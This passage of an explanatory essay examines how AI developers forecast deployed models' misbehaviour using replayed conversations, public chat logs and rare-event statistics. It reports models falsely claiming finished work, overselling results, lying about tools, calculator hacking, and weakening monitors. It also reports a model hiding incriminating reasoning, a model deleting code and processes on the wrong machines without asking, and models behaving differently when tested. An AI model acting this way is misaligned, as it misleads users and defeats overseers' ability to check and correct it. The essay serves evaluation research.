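- *The original session.* If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce accidents such as a dropped connection, which the researchers consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
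- *The code as it stood at the time.* The simulator can run commands that need no outside access and return the real output.
- *A database of tool calls and results from other sessions*, which shows what a typical result looks like.
- *Read-only access to network services*, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

Together, the four kinds of information raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, and each helped by itself. Over eight rounds, the researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the discriminator, the model that had to identify the real ending, so the discriminator had some chance to learn the simulator's weaknesses.

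A replay could fool a discriminator and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margins of error. So a good replay is possible in coding work, at least for sessions where the researchers could recover the full state of the code.

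The original session is less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it probably will if it misbehaves in a new way. Suppose the old model asked for permission when it lacked a password, and the new model goes looking for one. The old session doesn't show what the new model would have found, so the simulator has to generate the result. That result may determine whether the new model gets a chance to misuse a password at all.

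In the discussion under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, a commenter asked whether the few conversations in which the model mentions being tested are also the ones that matter most for safety. Someone replied that tool errors and other surprises are one trigger for these mentions, and suggested that this explains why the model mentioned tests slightly less often in replays without simulated tools than in real use. If so, those replays had fewer surprises than real conversations, and may have missed some misbehaviour that starts with a failed tool.

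### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation replaces a single reply, so it shows what the new model does next but not how the user would respond. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The error analysis offers some support for stopping at one reply. GPT-5.4's real conversations contained its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while the prefixes taken from GPT-5.2 contained GPT-5.2's replies. If a model's habits built up strongly over a conversation, the two sets of prefixes should have produced very different rates, but the rates differed by at most about 2.5 times. A model with a very different personality from its predecessor could still produce a larger difference.

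Some models may also treat another model's earlier replies differently from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were given transcripts in which an assistant had already begun to misbehave, recent models declined to continue much more often than older ones, though they rarely said that the earlier actions had been wrong. In a replay, a new model might therefore stop a deception that its predecessor had started. In real use, with no earlier deception to reject, it might start one itself.

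Faults are also harder to find in a replay because the user can't react to the new response. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes searching real conversations for unknown problems by looking for users whose mood gets worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained. A replay would end with the macro, so a judge would have to spot the mistake from the code and an ambiguous request.

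The limit is more serious for agents, because harm may come from a long series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it. In its account of those incidents, OpenAI says that a useful evaluation should match real use in the length of its runs as well as in their distribution. Replaying the final turn of a coding session partly achieves this, because that turn can include many tool calls, but it can't show what would have happened if the new model had run the session from the start.

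### What the judges can see

OpenAI uses the same LLM judges to produce the forecast and the figure it checks the forecast against. If a judge misses half of all lies about tools in both the replayed conversations and those after release, the forecast can match that figure perfectly while the true rate is twice as high as both. A successful check therefore shows that the measurements before and after release agree, but not that they are accurate. OpenAI had validated its judges separately for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may still be imperfect.

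Many of the judges for misaligned behaviour also depend on the model's chain of thought. For example, a claim counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue. If a model stops including such evidence in its reasoning, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour will fall even if its replies are as dishonest as before.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better than Sol in other tests of its actions,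 such as whether it made unauthorised transactions.

### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its safety reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how GPT-5.6 Sol would compare with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also predicts that Sol will falsely claim to have finished work about 30% less often.

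OpenAI counted a change as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many faults at once. With 20 faults, as in the earlier study, this threshold would produce about two false alarms on average if nothing had changed.

On the hard prompts, by contrast, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on sexual content but worse on gore, failing 29.2% of the time compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.5. Both sets of results were on record before the release, so they could be compared with real use to see which predicted it better.

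These forecasts compare GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated replies with GPT-5.5's on the same prefixes, so an error in the replay cancels out if it affects both models equally. For example, if the replay hides half of the instances of a fault in each model, the ratio between the two models' rates is still correct. But the same conditions may affect models differently. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude, GPT-4o and Llama models reacted in categorically different ways to changes in the scaffold (the software and instructions around a model). Two successive models from one company are probably more alike than these three, but calculator hacking became much more common from one such model to the next.

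OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to measure how faithful the replay was. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where most of the errors were small enough to be chance, and a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be chance. These figures don't account for changes in what users ask, so they are not comparable with the error of a full forecast. The simulation of Sol produced no calculator hacking, but this is only limited reassurance because the earlier simulation largely missed the same fault in GPT-5.4.

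The card does not report how accurate OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 were. OpenAI had made them by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, and had cautioned that drift in its traffic and processing made them imperfect. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates, and it promised to make such checks a priority. Forecasts lose much of their advantage over ordinary tests if nobody can check them. Running the old measurements alongside the new ones for one release should avoid this problem.

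The forecast for coding work at OpenAI was checked against actual use. It concerned actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The simulation suggested that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and when OpenAI's staff began using Sol, monitoring showed increases similar in size to those forecast. In one case, when Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, it shut down running processes and removed working copies of code on three others without asking. The forecast was not fully independent of the outcome, because some of the prefixes came from staff using a nearly finished version of Sol.

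In this newer simulation, a discriminator built on Sol mistook the replayed ending for the real one 42% of the time. The drop from 49.5% may mean that Sol is better at spotting replayed endings, or that its sessions are harder to simulate.

### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI developed the method, chose the faults, supplied the judges and holds the conversations. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, which limited how much they could adjust afterwards, and they reported corrections that weakened their case. But nobody outside the company can check the real rates. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) raises a related worry, that using an OpenAI judge to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models is like a company "marking its own homework".

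Other groups have used replays for narrower purposes. Anthropic tested new models for sycophancy by having them continue real conversations, but it chose conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, so the test could not predict how often the new models would be sycophantic after release. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a replay experiment with Claude Code sessions. Four research fellows outside the project donated about 3,000 transcripts. The researchers removed some sessions, including short ones and those with altered system prompts, and drew 50 at random from the rest.

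Fifty sessions are enough to compare the style of a test with that of real work, but far too few to forecast how often a model will misbehave. A model that did nothing wrong in all fifty could still misbehave in almost 6% of such sessions. The sessions also came from four research fellows, who are unlikely to use a coding agent the way the public does.

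## Can public chat logs stand in for private ones?

Developers have the conversations that best represent how people use their models, but usually can't share them because they are private. A university or government institute that wants to forecast how often ChatGPT misbehaves therefore needs a substitute. OpenAI tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations, by replaying them with newer models and comparing the results with ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts for three recent models were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, and were much less accurate for faults connected with tools and agents.

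### How WildChat was collected

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free use of two chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, were on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement and then confirm their consent to publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

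This arrangement affected who used the chatbots. Hugging Face mostly attracts people who work with computers, and links to the chatbots spread on Reddit. About 16% of the addresses were in Russia and 10% in China, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country at the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity also attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and most of those flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual. One jailbreak prompt that circulated online appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

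Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of the English conversations and found that 61.9% were for help with writing and only 6.7% were about coding, though they had expected this audience to ask many coding questions. Even if we know who was likely to use a service, it is hard to guess how its log is skewed.

The other large public log from that period, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is quite different. It contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models or compare two side by side. About half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default.

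| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Most common subject | Writing | Coding and software |
| Messages in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Users' messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | 6.1% | 3.1% |

Both logs contain real users' messages, but a tester could get different failure rates from them for the same model. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted, and they warn that their log's mix of topics may not match real use.

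### WildChat and Bing Copilot

Researchers with access to private logs can measure the skew directly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared an enlarged version of WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table shows the share of conversations on each of five subjects. Occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days and frequent users on at least 26.

| Subject | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
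|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even occasional users of WildChat's chatbots resembled Copilot's most active users more than its ordinary ones. Part of the difference comes from the product, because Copilot was attached to a search engine and about half or more of its conversations were simple requests for information. ChatGPT's traffic may be closer to WildChat's than Copilot's is.

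Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months. The overall mix of conversations changed several times as much, mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users. A log of early adopters can therefore become outdated even if their habits stay the same.

If developers published how often each subject comes up in private chats, outsiders could reweight WildChat to match without seeing any of them. But reweighting would not add examples of uses that barely existed in 2023, such as long tasks with tools.

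### The check against ChatGPT

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They used an LLM judge to check these replies for 19 faults and compared the fault rates with those in ChatGPT's private traffic.

The forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate 95% of the time. For a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that range is about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Such a forecast is too vague for many decisions, but it can still separate common faults from rare ones, because the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude. Forecasts and real rates correlated at .65.

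Average errors were smaller. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll give higher averages for WildChat because they added o3 and GPT-5. The two accounts can be compared on misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools:

| Average error with WildChat, misaligned behaviour | Three models | Five models |
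|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Judge does not see it | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

If these are simple averages that count each model equally, the error for o3 and GPT-5 must have been about a factor of five. WildChat's age would not explain that, because people used those two models closer to when it was collected.

Outside testers usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, so the second row is closer to their situation. Hiding the reasoning changed the error little on average, and the change was not statistically significant for the three models. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a judge can hardly detect without the reasoning.

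Outsiders have another disadvantage that this check did not measure. OpenAI generated the replies with the full ChatGPT system, including its safeguards. A university that uses the API may be testing a system that behaves differently. The large error for calculator hacking suggests that small differences in how replies are generated can matter a great deal.

WildChat was also moderately useful for comparing models. Tests on it correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations can also expose some new faults. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model was known to have this fault when people wrote the messages.

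### Where chat logs fall short

Sheahan and Carroll identified six faults they thought were most connected with agents, such as misreporting finished work and promising to continue in the background. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others.

The 37-fold difference can't be based on the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table. Six of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour are agent-related, so if their typical error were 37 times that of the other two, the average in the table would be far higher. A few extreme misses may account for most of the difference. But a separate score that allows for chance in rare events also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six agent-related kinds, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear.

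The check probably understates the problem for agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in OpenAI's coding agent. WildChat's conversations are also short. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### Newer public logs

Some newer logs cover kinds of chat that WildChat lacks. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 24,069 conversations with models that can search the web. The users had come to a website to compare two answers. *ShareChat* (2025) uses conversations that people shared through public links, so it probably leaves out many that were embarrassing or useless. More than 70% of its conversations are with ChatGPT and less than 1% are with Claude.

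The largest recent logs come from coding agents:

- *SWE-chat*, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe, has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Developers chose to install a tool that records their sessions.
- *AgentLogs* has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, from May 2025 to September 2026. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, could collect them without asking developers to sign up, because GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents on public projects.

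The way researchers collected each log determines which failures it can contain. SWE-chat contains only sessions that developers saved along with their code, so abandoned sessions are likely to be missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero, including them would lower the average success rating from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. AgentLogs includes failed sessions, but nearly all its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent, and none involve private code.

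Baumann and colleagues made a limited comparison between SWE-chat and private use. Claude Code's turns in SWE-chat were broadly consistent in length with what Anthropic had reported from its own data. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's report. A public log can therefore match private use in one respect and differ in another that matters for safety.

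Misbehaviour can differ even more. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce's Docent team, 2026) used the same judges on SWE-chat and on the research organisation's own coding sessions. The judges looked for severe cases of *overselling*, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and *monitor evasion*, where it weakens checks on its work without permission.

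| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from at least 3,600 sessions, so chance cannot explain the gap. Differences in models, users and tasks could all have contributed. If Transluce had used SWE-chat to forecast how often its own agents oversell, the forecast would have been roughly 18 times too high.

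Even AgentLogs is small compared with private traffic. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 alone. But a larger log from the same kinds of project would have the same bias, as with the generated questions in Warsaw.

One practical advantage of replaying public coding logs is that, when the code is also public, a tester can often restore it as it stood at the time. Access to the code in that state helped make OpenAI's simulated tools convincing. Other researchers have turned SWE-chat sessions into tasks an agent can run. The next step would be for a developer to replay such a log and check the forecasts against its own agents' traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

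### Ranking models from different companies

A public log also lets researchers give models from competing companies the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll took 10,000 WildChat prompts and collected replies from 15 models made by four companies. They had GPT-5.4 check each reply for anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults, and ranked the models by how often it flagged their replies.

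Anthropic had published Petri scores for 11 of the same models, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some names from release dates. The two rankings had a rank correlation of .973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri stages long, invented scenarios about dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests.

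The judge was a model from OpenAI, one of the ranked companies. It wasn't shown which model had written each reply, but it may have given higher scores to replies that followed OpenAI's policies. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri, a competitor's tool, is better evidence that any bias did not greatly affect the order. Using human judges or models from other companies could test this directly.

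WildChat may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others, since the earlier replies in its conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it works equally well for other companies' models. Those companies would need to compare forecasts based on WildChat with their own traffic.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and do not choose between them. Models may have a general tendency to behave well or badly that appears in both ordinary chats and dangerous situations. If so, an easily run test on public conversations would give some indication of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. The two tests would then agree because they measure much the same thing, and we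 could learn little about rare, severe misconduct from either ranking.

The WildChat ranking must depend on frequent faults, because a fault that occurs in one of 10,000 replies changes a model's score by only 0.01 percentage points. The two rankings may also agree partly because newer models generally did better on both tests. Any two measures that improve with each generation will rank a mix of old and new models similarly.

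Testers could separate the explanations by recalculating the Petri scores from severe misconduct alone, such as undermining oversight, and comparing models released at about the same time. If the WildChat ranking still matched, that would support a general tendency. If it no longer matched, ordinary faults or release dates probably produced the original match. Testers could also train one copy of a model to make fewer ordinary mistakes, without targeting severe misconduct, and check whether severe misconduct also became less common. Both tests would need many audits of each model, because severe misconduct is rarer than the ordinary faults that now count toward the overall score.

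## What does a random sample of ordinary use miss?

A random sample of ordinary use will seldom contain a very rare failure, even if the log it comes from represents that use well. Developers can partly solve this by deliberately testing rare situations and correcting the results for how often those situations occur. But the correction cannot account for situations missing from the test set. Matching the frequencies in past use may also be the wrong goal when testing how a model handles attackers or new abilities.

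### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and a tester draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly sampled conversations falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who finds no failures in n conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,500 conversations without a failure, the model could still fail as often as once in 500.

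Drug companies use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, because its upper bound depends only on the number of patients. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

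If a random sample of n conversations with an AI model shows no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This assumes that every failure is detected and that the conversations are independent. If an LLM judge recognises only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a failure depended entirely on who the user was, a million conversations from 50,000 people would count as only about 50,000 independent draws.

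Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including at least one such failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to sample about 30 million. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily.

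Even 30 million conversations would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If exactly one of them contained the failure, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 1.2 billion to one in 5.4 million. A judge that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would also raise 3,000 false alarms in a sample that size, where only about three real failures would be expected.

### The smallest new fault OpenAI expected to find

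Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example, because a single odd reply may not stand out. Before searching GPT-5.4's real traffic for new faults, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a fault would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new faults.

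The chance of missing any fault above the threshold had to be at most 5%, which left 0.5% for each of the ten faults. A fault expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The sample had about 700,000 replies, so the threshold was 20 in 700,000, or one reply in 35,000 (0.00286%).

By the rule of three, a sample of about 700,000 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 233,000 replies. For the same chance of including at least ten examples of each of ten faults, each fault would have to be almost seven times as common.

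The audit found no new fault in GPT-5.4. If the assumptions hold, any new fault occurred in fewer than one in 35,000 replies, which could still mean up to 28,600 cases a day in a service that writes a billion replies a day. One assumption, that the audit notices any fault that appears ten times in the sample, is hard to check. The main evidence for it is that the audit could find calculator hacking, but that fault was fairly common.

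### Testing rare situations on purpose

A tester can include many more rare situations than real use would supply and then correct for the excess. The correction uses *importance weights*. A situation's weight is its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test set, or w(s) = p(s)/q(s). Multiplying each result by its weight recovers the failure rate in real use, because

Σ q(s) × w(s) × f(s) = Σ p(s) × f(s).

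In the earlier example, 98% of real use was ordinary requests and 2% was crises, but the test contained equal numbers of each. The table shows the correction for model A in a test of 1,000 situations.

| | Ordinary requests | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 98% | 2% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 25 |
| Weighted failures | 0.98 | 1.00 |

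The weighted failures add up to 1.98 per 1,000, which is A's true rate of 0.198%.

Uneven weights usually make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of random draws that would be equally informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (500 × 1.96² + 500 × 0.04²) ≈ 520.

For something that varies equally in both kinds of situation, such as the length of a reply, the 1,000 weighted results therefore give about the same precision as 520 random ones. The loss of precision can be smaller for failure rates. Model A's results vary much more in crises than in ordinary requests, so the extra crises offset the loss. The standard error of its overall failure rate is 0.14 percentage points with either the half-and-half test or a random sample of 1,000. For model B, the half-and-half test is about as precise as 610 random draws.

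*Stratified sampling* divides situations into groups, samples each group separately and combines the results in proportion to how common each group is. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample of fixed size to get the most precise estimate. Each group's share should be proportional to its frequency in the population times the standard deviation of the results within it. For model A, about 12% of the test should be crises, which would reduce the standard error to 0.11 points, as good as a random sample of almost 1,600 situations.

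The weights also make such an estimate fragile. In the half-and-half test, a failure in an ordinary request counts 49 times as much as a failure in a crisis. One more failure among the ordinary requests would raise A's estimated rate by 0.196 points, roughly doubling it. If a classifier mislabels a few crises as ordinary requests, failures in those few can dominate the estimate.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future way to find failures as rare as one in 10 million. Suppose all such failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations where an agent holds someone's password. Within that group the failure rate is one in 10,000, so 30,000 replays would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer would still have to search 30 million conversations to find the 30,000, but a filter that uses little compute could do that. The developer also needs to know which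 group to sample, because these replays will not reveal failures that happen in conversations without a password.

### Estimating rare replies

A failure can be rare because few users create the situation for it or because the model seldom gives the bad reply in that situation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test that used only the most likely answer to each request would have missed the difference between the two models.

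Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers instead altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is *importance sampling*, with the same kind of weights applied to answers instead of situations.

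For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives them one time in ten, so each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate will be about 50 × (1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

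The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results, including when measuring sycophancy and made-up facts on 20 leading but harmless questions. It requires that the altered model can produce every answer the original can. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its results. The tests covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

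A test set with one wording of each request may badly misjudge the risk from real users, who will phrase the same request in many ways. Researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to defeat the safeguards. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Nobody could check the smallest estimates by plain sampling, but the researchers confirmed that the riskiest rewrites quickly produced harmful answers.

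### Forecasting the worst of many requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst request would be in a much larger deployment. For each request, they estimated the probability p that the model would show a given behaviour, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of requests.

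Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let p(n) be the probability of the behaviour that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −log p(n), using natural logarithms, is 20 at n = 100 and 15 at n = 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, so at n = 100,000 the value is 15 × 0.75², or about 8.4. The probability of the behaviour rises from about three in 10 million for the worst of 1,000 requests to about two in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

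They applied this to requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives false reassurance.

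Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with freely sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because a language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions. The method can therefore use a small sample to forecast results for a larger one from the same source, but it cannot use imagined requests to forecast results for real users. Jones and colleagues also left out attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

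### When searching for the failure does not work

Some failures are so rare that a tester may never find an example. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate the probability of such failures. They used very small language models, with one to four layers, and asked how often random input would make a particular word or part of a word the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with more than four billion random inputs per model and type of input, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

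One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the output and then applies importance weights. Another group, called *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find such an input. The best of these methods records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones, which is enough to estimate much smaller probabilities if the two parts are independent.

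Searching worked better on average, and both approaches beat plain random sampling. But a search must fail in some cases. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate because the outputs are spread evenly.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. They tried *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their version moves the model's internal activity towards the rare output step by step.

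The best method depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to estimate too high, a bias that a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer.

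These methods are not ready for a commercial chatbot. Both teams used tiny models, with random strings of words as input and a single word or part of a word as output, whereas a dangerous action by an agent may take hundreds of steps. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but suggest that another model's verdict on a long output could serve as the single word.

### Where weights cannot help

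All these corrections work only for situations that the test sometimes includes. A distribution's *support* is the set of situations it can produce. If a situation occurs in real use but lies outside the support of the test distribution, q(s) is zero and the weight p(s)/q(s) is undefined. The tester can then learn nothing about that situation from the test without assuming that the model behaves there as it does somewhere else.

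If a test can never sample a share u of real use, failures in that share add between 0 and u to the true failure rate, and the test can't estimate how much. For example, if 0.5% of conversations involve a new email tool that no test includes, the test could miss failures in up to 0.5% of all conversations, which is about two and a half times model A's whole failure rate of 0.198%.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, proved a related result about a classifier that learns from synthetic examples to sort inputs into two classes. If the correct class depends on the input in the same way for real and synthetic examples, the outcome of training depends on how the set of possible real inputs overlaps with the set of possible synthetic inputs.

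- If the synthetic data covers all the real data and the importance weights have an upper limit, training on synthetic data works. With n examples, the extra error on real data compared with the best possible classifier is at most about √(ε + c/√n), where ε reflects how well the best available model fits the synthetic data and c is a constant.
- If the synthetic data misses part of the real data, a sufficiently flexible type of model includes a classifier that is almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as bad as possible on the missed part. More synthetic data cannot expose it, because it differs from a good classifier only where the synthetic data never goes.
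- If the supports do not overlap at all, the same can happen on all of the real data, even when every real example has a synthetic one very close to it.

A guarantee is possible again if neither the classifier nor the true answer can change abruptly between similar inputs. The extra error is then at most the chance that a real example lies too far from the synthetic examples the classifier gets right.

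The researchers tested this on pictures of bears and big cats. Four image generators made 32,200 synthetic images from written descriptions of real photographs. The researchers deliberately trained one classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with wrong labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. They stress that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. Among 90 classifiers that they trained normally on synthetic images, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones.

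### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem does not directly cover language models, which write open-ended replies instead of choosing between two classes. Support also works differently for text, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. In principle, a model that writes prompts could therefore produce any message a real user might send, so the favourable case would seem to apply.

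But for practical purposes, a situation is missing if the generator almost never produces it. If the generator would write a certain kind of message only once in a trillion attempts, no training set will contain it. Its importance weight would also be enormous, and the guarantee gets weaker as the largest weight grows. The Warsaw generator could presumably have written "Timetable?", but a developer might wait a very long time for it to do so.

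The part of the theorem about missing data has a closer parallel in alignment, because a model that behaves well in tests and badly in real use resembles the classifier with the reversed labels. Such a model must be able to tell tests from real use, and GPT-5.2 could recognise almost all conventional tests when asked. So good results on recognisable tests cannot rule out such a model, however many tests there are. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce one, and the 90 ordinary classifiers are some evidence that it isn't.

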